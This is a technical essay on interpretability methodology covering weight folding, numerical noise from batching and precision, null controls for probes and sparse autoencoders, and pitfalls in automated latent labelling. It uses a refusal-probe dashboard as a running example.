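The documentation warns against switching this mode on twice, which repeats the centering. In exact arithmetic, a second centering changes nothing because the mean is already zero. Folding twice could do more damage, since a LayerNorm scale of 2 left in place after the first pass would double the next matrix again. The documentation mentions only the centering, so the harm may be limited to rounding errors.

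### Which coordinates a logit lens should use

For a logit lens, TransformerLens recommends processed weights and calls the attributions from raw weights "different (wrong)". In nnterp, Dumas built a logit lens that works on unmodified Hugging Face models. Both approaches can be right, depending on what the rest of the code does.

Suppose the final normalization has reduced an activation to (1, 1), before applying learned scales of 2 and 0.5, and the output matrix has the column (1, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 3) for "Sorry". The model's logits are 2 for "Sure" and 1.5 for "Sorry". A lens that omits the scales gets 1 and 3, so it wrongly shows "Sorry" as the more likely output. Folding the scales into the output matrix changes the columns to (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), so the same lens gets the correct logits. A lens that applies the complete normalization gives the same ranking with or without folding.

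The case for processed weights is stronger in direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into the amounts that individual components add. With raw weights, a component that adds 5 to every logit appears to push the model towards "Sorry" by 5, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Centering the output matrix removes that contribution. Attributing the difference between the "Sorry" and "Sure" logits also removes it, even with raw weights, because the constant cancels.

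Even after the weights are processed, LayerNorm still divides by a number that depends on the whole activation, because folding can't remove that division. Attribution usually treats the divisor as fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared the attribution for each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the head's measured direct effect. The two differed, and the difference disappeared in versions of the model without LayerNorm.

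A signal that appears in only one of two equivalent coordinate systems needs explaining, because the model computes the same output in both. For example, the raw activations (3, 1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 3, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a researcher might conclude that they represent similar things. After subtracting each vector's mean, they point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. In a LayerNorm model, the later layers receive these opposite directions.

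Probes can also detect information in the activations that the model can't use from there. Suppose a probe finds refusal in raw GPT-2 activations but fails when retrained on activations with the mean of their coordinates subtracted. The original probe was probably relying on that mean, which LayerNorm removes before any later component reads the activations.

Even the measured effect of switching off an attention head can depend on how the weights are written. With raw weights, setting the head's output to zero also removes its value bias. If that bias has been folded into the layer's shared output bias, it stays. Two researchers could therefore measure different effects for the same head without either making a coding error.

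### Rounding and the batch

Even without any processing, the two runs may differ slightly. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The effect is larger in the 16-bit (half-precision) formats that most language models run in, because float32 stores 23 binary digits for the fraction of a number, while float16 stores 10 and bfloat16 stores 7.

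An inspection tool can change the order of additions without changing the model itself. Dumas notes that reading attention probabilities requires switching to a slower implementation of attention, known as "eager", because some fast ones, such as FlashAttention, don't make them available. A researcher can measure the effect of this switch by comparing a plain run with fast attention to a plain run with eager attention, and then measure the effect of the tool by comparing the plain eager run to an instrumented eager run.

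A more common cause is the batch, the group of prompts that a model processes together. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 repeats of one matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same numbers. But multiplying one row of a matrix alone gave a different answer from multiplying it along with 2,047 other rows, because the software added the products in a different order for the larger job. The answers differed by as much as 1,669, a gap that large because each was a sum of 4,096 products, some close to a million. On a shared server, a user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests.

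Batch size may matter mostly because it affects which low-level routines the software runs. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured differences of 0.17 to 0.22 nats (a unit of log-probability) per 768-token sequence whenever the order of additions changed. When the software kept the same routines, runs with batches of 8 and 256 sequences agreed on 99.3 percent of token log-probabilities.

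A text's position within the batch can also change the result. Thinking Machines expects most matrix libraries to give a prompt the same result in any row, but *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that moving a text to another row changed GPT-2's logits by about 0.00001, even in float32. For a strict parity test, it is safest to keep the entire batch the same in both runs. Scheduling, precision settings and software versions may still cause differences, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026).

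### How much activations and readouts move

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these effects on activations by running three models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and comparing the activations at the last token of each prompt. The table gives the median change as a share of the activation vector's length.

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | None for nearly all prompts |
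| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | None for nearly all prompts |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | Model failed | 0.00005% |

Gemma failed in float16 because its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. From the middle layers on, every stored activation was "not a number", and so was every logit. A researcher who chose float16 to save memory could not have interpreted those layers or the model's output.

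Khatri then trained 768 probes on activations from one setting and tested them on the others. At the prompt, 0.076 percent of the probes' classifications changed. In the text the model generated, 12.9 percent changed where two runs had produced different tokens, compared with at most 0.15 percent where the tokens matched. The arithmetic had little direct effect on the probes and changed their classifications mainly by changing the generated text.

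Tiny numerical differences can change a model's output when two tokens are almost tied for most likely. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama in bfloat16 and float16, always taking the most likely token. The two formats produced different text for 59 of 100 maths prompts. At the step where the texts first differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in prompts where the texts agreed. Rounding errors inside the layers were about as large in both groups. A completely different answer when a tool is attached is therefore poor evidence that the tool has disturbed the model badly.

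In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's answers diverged across these setups on over 90 percent of a set of maths problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2 percent in float32.

A parity test should feed both runs the same saved text instead of letting each generate its own. It should also compare results prompt by prompt, because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B answered 27 percent of maths problems correctly in one format and 28 percent in the other, although 19 of 100 answers had changed between right and wrong.

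### When rounding picks a different expert

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding error. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, rounding can change which one runs, and the layer's output may then change by much more than the rounding error.

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports a test on Mixtral in half precision, in which the absolute error of the logits, compared with the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The page recommends skipping the weight processing or using higher precision. Skipping helps because folding is mathematically exact, but the computer has to round each new weight before storing it.

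Different software can cause far more switching between experts than the Mixtral figure might suggest. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two engines, one for generating text and one for training. About 10 percent of the routers' decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

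When Ma and colleagues recorded the first engine's expert choices and forced the second engine to reuse them, the divergence between the engines' output probabilities fell by half, almost to the level seen in an ordinary model. A researcher could use the same technique in a parity test. If forcing the plain run's choices on the instrumented run removes the difference between them, expert switching caused it, though the tool may still have triggered the switching.

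### Measuring the noise floor

To judge whether a difference comes from the tool, a researcher needs to know how much the results vary without it. The researcher can measure this variation, called the noise floor, by running the plain model repeatedly.

Running the same script ten times usually won't measure the noise floor. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), repeated runs with the same batch size gave identical scores, so this method would have put the noise floor at zero and made any effect of a tool look significant. Changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved the scores of answer options by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) ran prompts alone and in batches of 50. The largest logit change for each prompt averaged 0.28, and the most likely token changed for 1.0 percent of prompts.

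The repeated runs without the tool should vary things that ought not to matter, such as the batch size and the other prompts in the batch. If the tool forces the model to use different attention code, some of these plain runs should use that code too. The researcher records the same quantity in every run, such as the layer 14 activation or the refusal score, and notes how much it varies across the plain runs. Suppose they differ by up to 1.4 percent. If a run with the tool differs from them by 1.1 percent, that is within the noise, but a difference of 20 percent needs an explanation.

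A difference within the noise doesn't prove that the tool has no effect. If rounding contributes 1 percent, a leftover steering vector that adds 0.5 percent to each activation would be hard to see on any one prompt. But the vector points the same way every time, whereas Khatri found that changes in batch size caused no consistent drift. Averaging the differences between instrumented and plain activations over 400 prompts should therefore reduce the random part by a factor of about 20, to 0.05 percent, and leave the vector's 0.5 percent unchanged. This assumes that the rounding errors on different prompts are independent.

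Repeating both runs in float32 can also help distinguish rounding error from a leftover vector. In Khatri's Gemma experiments, the effect of batch size was about 10,000 times smaller in float32 than in bfloat16. A leftover vector would stay roughly the same size. If a difference shrinks along with the rounding error, it was almost certainly numerical. Expert switching can complicate this test because a single changed choice of expert has a large effect in any format.

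A noise floor applies only to the quantity the researcher measured. Khatri's probes hardly changed in bfloat16, but lists of each activation's ten nearest neighbours were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.95 between runs. A dashboard that labels a prompt "refusal" because its nearest neighbour was a refusal may therefore change the label when only the batch size changes, even in a setup where a probe would be steady.

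## Controls in which there is nothing to find

In a 2009 brain-scanning study, a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people because the standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image model's trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a model's answer, still looked plausible.

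Both experiments were null controls, in which the researchers ran an ordinary analysis where the thing it was meant to find could not exist. The engineer with the shed question now needs a null control too, because the readout might give a similar score for activations that have nothing to do with refusal, even though the 0.91 comes from layer 14 and the inspection tool hasn't changed it.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a null control for probes called a control task. It leaves the network alone and changes what the probe has to predict. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "lock" might get tag 7 in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags. A probe that predicts them must have memorised which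 word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a small probe might score 95 percent on parts of speech and 65 percent on random tags, which gives a selectivity of 30 points. A larger probe might score 96 and 93 percent, for a selectivity of 3 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network, because it could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising words.

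Refusal needs a different control task because it is a property of a whole prompt, and most prompts occur only once. If the engineer gave each prompt a random label, any probe would score at chance on new prompts. It would be better to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the main verb. Every request with "open" might be labeled "refuse", and every request with "bake" might be labeled "answer". If a probe does as well on this task as on real refusals, it can easily decode the verb from the activations, and its refusal score may depend on the verb too.

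### What each control removes

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The input text and the architecture |
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The activations and all their correlations |
| Random directions | Whatever the readout learned | The trained network's activations |
| Rotated residual stream | The coordinates that a readout expects | The lengths of activations and the angles between them |
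| Another model's activations | Whatever only this model computes | The input, and whatever both models compute from it |

A control is only useful if it removes the thing in dispute. Rotation shows how easy this is to get wrong. The researcher multiplies every activation h by the same random orthogonal matrix R, which turns all the vectors together without stretching them. An existing probe with weights w then computes

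w · (Rh) = (Rᵀw) · h

so it reads what amounts to a random direction of the original activations. If the dashboard still shows 0.91 for the shed question and for everything else, the probe's direction never mattered, and its constant b probably produces the score.

A new linear probe trained on the rotated activations can learn the weights Rw. Since (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h, these weights work exactly as well as the old probe's weights did on the original activations. Rotation can therefore test a fixed probe or a claim about one particular neuron, but not the claim that some direction in layer 14 represents refusal.

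Random directions can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a random one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction drawn uniformly at random will mostly miss the high-variance ones. Drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations gives a stricter control.

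Causal analyses need the same precautions, and a model that describes activations in words needs a comparison run without the activations.

### A random BERT that can tell good reviews from bad

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, an early transformer. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They then tested each layer's principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

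A probe on the same random activations also did better than guessing on sentences outside its training set. Correcting for multiple tests won't explain this away, because the information really is there. Even a random embedding table gives "terrible" the same vector every time. Before any layer runs, leaving aside the vectors that mark word positions, the average activation of a sentence with n words is

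(e(word 1) + e(word 2) + … + e(word n)) / n

where e is the embedding. Every sentence with "terrible" in it contains a share of that word's vector, and a probe can learn to look for it. The random layers blur the vector but don't erase it.

In a larger test on 1,000 sentences, the researchers then compared the pretrained BERT with 100 random versions. All the pretrained layers beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap between the pretrained and random networks did widen towards the later layers.

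BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Individual words give away most film reviews, so even a random network is a strong baseline. A harder and more informative test would use sentences that differ only in word order, such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", which have identical average word vectors because they contain the same words. If pretrained BERT separates such pairs and random versions don't, the difference comes from training.

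The same test gave a mixed result for parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers stood out from random networks, and by much less than from a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but mostly because parts of speech can be predicted from the word itself.

In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. At the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

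That result is clearly better than the null, and it supports the claim that training improved the model's map of the world. If the null had used random embeddings too, geography that was already in the embeddings would have been wrongly attributed to the layers. But even a difference of 25 standard deviations doesn't show that the model uses these coordinates for anything.

### How many null runs are enough

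To turn such a comparison into a test, a researcher computes a score once for the real network and B times for null versions of it. If k of the null scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the real run. If the network is no different from the null versions, its score is just one more draw, and the chance that it beats all the others is at most 1/(B + 1).

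With 20 null runs (B = 20), the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is below 0.05, so 20 runs are enough for one label that the researcher fixed in advance, as long as none of them matches the real score. A single match raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. With B = 100, p stays below 0.05 with up to four matches.

The numbers change completely if the researcher finds the label by searching. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and the engineer picks the one that best separates refused prompts from accepted ones. Even if no latent has anything to do with refusal, about 819 of them (5 percent) will have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of candidates:

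1 / (B + 1) ≤ 0.05 / 16,384, so B + 1 ≥ 327,680

The engineer now needs about 327,680 null runs, and the chosen latent has to beat every one.

This may be feasible for shuffled labels, because a program can reuse the stored activations and only has to recompute the scores. It is infeasible for random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single GPU. At that rate, training 327,680 of them would take almost 450 years.

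Two other methods take less computation. The engineer can repeat the whole search in each null run by shuffling the labels, scoring all 16,384 latents, and keeping only the best score. If the best latent on the real labels beats the best latent in each of 20 shuffles, the p-value is 1/21, which already accounts for the search. Or the engineer can pick a latent using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Because the latent is chosen before the test, 20 null runs are again enough.

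Shuffling also has to keep any groups in the data intact. If a set of prompts contains ten paraphrases of each request, the ten labels for each request should move together. Otherwise the shuffled labels will differ within a group, which the real labels never do, and the real result will exceed the shuffled results too easily.

### Fake copies of each latent

Sometimes a researcher wants a list of relevant latents, not just the best one. The Bonferroni correction is very strict for this purpose because it limits the chance of even one false entry. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of entries that are false.

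Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for SAE latents with a method called model-X knockoffs. The method adds a synthetic partner, or knockoff, for each latent. Knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents, but the program generates them without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives all the latents and all the knockoffs, and each latent gets the score

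W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

A latent that tells the classifier nothing new is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with a strongly negative W is therefore a fair estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. For a target rate of 0.1, the method selects every latent with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

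(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, kept the 512 most active latents, and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have put the ratio just above 0.1.

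The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs match the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but an SAE latent is exactly zero on many inputs, which a Gaussian variable almost never is. So the actual false discovery rate could be higher than 10 percent.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75 percent of the tested latents carry no signal for the task. That doesn't follow, because two latents that carry the same information can each seem dispensable when the classifier has both, and a real but weak connection can fall below the threshold. The selected latents' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the others, but selecting the latents with the highest W guarantees some gap.

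The biggest gap is that a latent can correlate with the labels without reflecting anything the network learned. Knockoffs address chance correlations, but the correlation between activations and sentiment in the random BERT wasn't due to chance, so an SAE trained on that network could pass a knockoff test too. A researcher who calls the 129 latents genuine computational patterns also needs to compare them with latents from a network with random weights.

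### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

That comparison exists for SAEs in general. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
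- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "lock" had a different vector every time it occurred

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then judged from each description whether marked tokens were ones that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 means the description was no help.

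For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with noise in place of embeddings scored near 0.5. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also often similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which description scores separated trained from random networks well.

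The descriptions of latents in the random networks were probably correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. "Active on the word 'lock'" can be an accurate description of a latent in a random network, and it is much easier to get right than "active when the user wants to get into a place without permission".

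This makes the random network a hard control to beat on description scores, but an easy one for a claim about abstraction. The version with noisy embeddings is too easy to beat for almost any purpose, because it destroys the identity of the words as well as everything the model might do with them. A researcher who used only that control would have concluded that the description scores work.

Heap and colleagues consider the objection that their random networks do contain something to find. A random network still performs a computation, and an SAE may describe it faithfully. They suggest that random layers either preserve a structure already present in language, a mixture of many rarely used elements, or create such a structure themselves, but they leave open which is right. Either way, the latents are artifacts only if one claims that the model learned them. Earlier researchers found that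 in chess, where a knight fork isn't visible in any single token, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

For the refusal dashboard, a good description score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned. The engineer can get better evidence by checking how many different words activate the latent. A random network could produce a latent that responds only to "lock" and "bomb", but is unlikely to produce one that responds to dangerous requests in several languages with no words in common.

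### When randomization rewards noise or changes too little

Researchers can also check that an analysis gives a different result once the network's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way, and some researchers later rejected methods whose maps changed too little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with using the test to rank methods.

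The test measures how similar two maps A and B are, one from before randomization and one from after. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, contains the factor

(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The maps look completely different, which counts as a perfect result. A method that ignores the model and draws random dots will therefore pass. A refusal readout that gives a different answer each time would pass a test of this kind too, so the engineer should first check that its score stays the same when nothing changes.

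The other problem is that randomizing part of a network may leave most of its behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, an image model, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, so the input can still get past a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output, the model's scores for 1,000 image classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful saliency map should then look similar before and after randomization, and the test would penalize it for that. This may explain why guided backpropagation did badly on the randomization test but beat several gradient-based methods when the researchers hid parts of an image and measured how the prediction changed.

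A transformer's residual stream can carry information past a layer unchanged. If an engineer randomizes only layer 14 and a probe for refusal still works, refusal information from layer 13 may have reached the probe through the stream. The result would count against the claim that layer 14 computes refusal, but not against the claim that the model does. To test the second claim, the engineer has to randomize every layer that could contribute.

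### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Heap and colleagues removed what the model had learned and trained the SAE as usual. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and stopped parts of the SAE from learning.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each artificial activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, each with exactly 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By chance, the closest of 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of only about a third.

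They compared recovery with explained variance, a common measure of an SAE's quality:

explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 with an explained variance of about 0.67.

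So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. The 7 to 9 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for real models, because nobody knows how many features a real activation contains, and the artificial features were independent of each other, which real ones aren't. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, at least when all the features were equally common.

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted SAEs for comparison. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. The first SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed. The second had a random encoder and learned only its thresholds and decoder. The third could change its decoder directions during training, but each had to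 keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The idea for the third came from an ordinary SAE that reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved. Its final explained variance was 0.86.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful latent. For the editing score, the researchers replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, this would change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

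| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Guessing, or changing nothing | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. But the two baseline scores come from different SAEs, and the random decoder that scores 0.69 on probing scores 0.554 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact alone and never change the intended one. The random decoder's editing score is therefore much closer to that of an edit that does nothing than to the trained SAE's.

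The SAE with the 0.73 is not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In the formula

new direction = 0.8 × random direction + 0.6 × learned direction

the learned part can point anywhere at right angles to the random one, so a latent could end up with a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. For two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the typical figure is about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given feature. That rules out a close match but leaves room for a useful partial one. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the explained variance fell to 0.691, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681. At 0.95 the learned part can be at most 0.31, so this result is better support for their argument than the headline figures.

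Across two models, several layers and three seeds per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Full training seems to help, but by less than one would expect if the scores mostly measured whether an SAE had found the model's features.

The results for labels are more worrying. A language model described 200 latents from each SAE. Predictions based on these descriptions had an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start. Even with a random encoder, about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7. One description from the handicapped SAEs covered words for kindness and positive traits.

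A random encoder can produce such latents because it still reads a trained model's activations. If texts about kindness have similar activations, some of the 73,728 random directions will happen to point towards them. The description is accurate, and the model may well represent kindness, but the latent doesn't show that the model uses this direction as a unit. An engineer who finds a "refusal" latent can compare it with the best "refusal" latent from an SAE with a random encoder. If the two separate refused from accepted prompts equally well, the trained SAE's latent scores well because the dictionary is large.

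### A detection that stands while the names fall

A random dictionary can support one part of a result and undercut another. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, studied how fine-tuning changes Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the model briefly on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software. Before and after, they ran 500 ordinary texts through it and recorded which SAE latents at layer 14 were active together with which latents at layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs each time and computed

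distance = 1 − (pairs in both lists) / (pairs in either list)

Fine-tuning moved the list by 0.057 to 0.061, clearly more than the 0.034 to 0.038 that separated repeated fine-tuning runs from each other.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, keeping the number of latents and the number active at a time. The random dictionary also detected the fine-tuning when they compared the change with the variation among a set of reinforcement-learning runs. They tried only one random draw, so its reliability is unclear. The result makes sense, though, because if fine-tuning shifts the activations, it shifts them along many directions at once, and a large set of random directions will register the shift.

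The detection therefore doesn't depend on the trained SAE, which makes it more credible, but it also isn't evidence that the latents are named correctly. With the trained SAE, much of what disappeared after fine-tuning involved a single latent at layer 22, which responds to numbers, white space and markup. Chen and colleagues consider it plausible that the model had learned to attend less to boilerplate. The detection isn't evidence for that explanation, because the random dictionary detected the change without any latent for boilerplate.

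They also used the model before fine-tuning as a null, which is often easier to obtain than random weights. In a version of Qwen that they had trained with reinforcement learning, the top 1 percent of active latents at layer 22 received a large share of all the connection strength. The share was far lower when they randomly rearranged the network of pairs, so the concentration was not due to chance. But it was not evidence of an effect of reinforcement learning either, because the share was 42.7 percent in the original model, with nearly all the same latents at the top.

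Their study is also subject to the limit on p-values. The change after fine-tuning was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between four repeated runs. But they prove that k reruns cannot guarantee better than p ≤ 1/(k + 1) if the only assumption is that the original model is interchangeable with the reruns. Four reruns therefore give 1/5 at best, however large the effect. They later made 20 reruns, all of which lay outside the range of variation, and reached 1/21.

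### Reading one model's future from another model's activations

Even if the refusal probe outperforms controls that use random weights, shuffled labels and random directions, it may not be detecting anything about this model's upcoming reply. The request alone might be enough to predict a refusal, in which case a probe trained on any competent language model's activations could also predict it.

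In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this for a similar claim, that language models contain information in advance about whether they will answer a question correctly. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, they trained a probe on its activations at the end of the question to predict whether its answer would be right. They then trained probes to predict whether that same model's answer would be right from the other two models' activations.

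On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations usually predicted a model's mistakes about as accurately as probes on its own. This was true for all three models in maths and for two of the three on factual questions. For example, a probe on Llama could predict Qwen's mistakes about as well as a probe on Qwen. Without this control, the high accuracy of probes on a model's own activations would have looked like self-knowledge.

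The null may have been too strict, however. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the maths problems. If Llama's activations predict whether Llama will answer correctly, they will usually predict whether Qwen will too, even though they contain nothing about Qwen.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They kept the probes they had trained on all the questions, because training new ones on the disagreements would have let a probe predict the other model's result and reverse it. On these questions, a model's own activations did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5 percent. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, as it might if the model were retrieving a fact. They found no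 advantage at any layer for maths.

The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret because the test handicaps the probe on Llama. On a question where the models disagree, a signal about Llama's own success is misleading for predicting Qwen's. But this handicap exists only if Llama's activations contain something specific to Llama. Since the advantage appeared for all three models, some private information probably exists. The models may all compute much the same thing about a maths problem's difficulty, so the maths result doesn't show that they compute nothing about it.

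For the dashboard, the engineer would train a probe on a second model's activations to predict the first model's refusals. If this probe does as well as the original, the engineer would then collect requests that only one of the two models refuses. The shed question might be one, since a cautious model could suspect a burglar is asking while another explains how to remove the hinges. If the original probe does no better than the second on these requests, its 0.91 reflects how dangerous the question sounds, and the engineer has no grounds for treating it as the first model's refusal.

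## Testing labels written by a second language model

If the refusal score passes these controls, it probably reflects something the model learned, but its label may come from a second language model. Interpretability tools use language models to supply labels in two ways. In automated labelling, the second model names a latent from the texts that activate it most. In verbalization, the second model, called a verbalizer, receives the activation itself in place of a word in its prompt and answers a question about it.

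Both methods can produce a sensible label that doesn't come from the model under study. A labelling model will describe whatever its example texts have in common, even if the similarity is accidental. A verbalizer can draw on its own training. Once it detects that the prompt is about a lock, it can predict that a cautious chat model might refuse, and the engineer could have got the same prediction by giving the verbalizer the prompt.

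### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how much a label can depend on the choice of example texts. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, picked neurons from its last layer, and read the ten sentences from each collection that most activated each neuron.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of particular songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. Those from a sample of novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A labelling model that saw only one of these lists could reasonably have written "questions about song meanings" or "dated historical events".

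Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from the top of a list or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that lie furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with the furthest in another.

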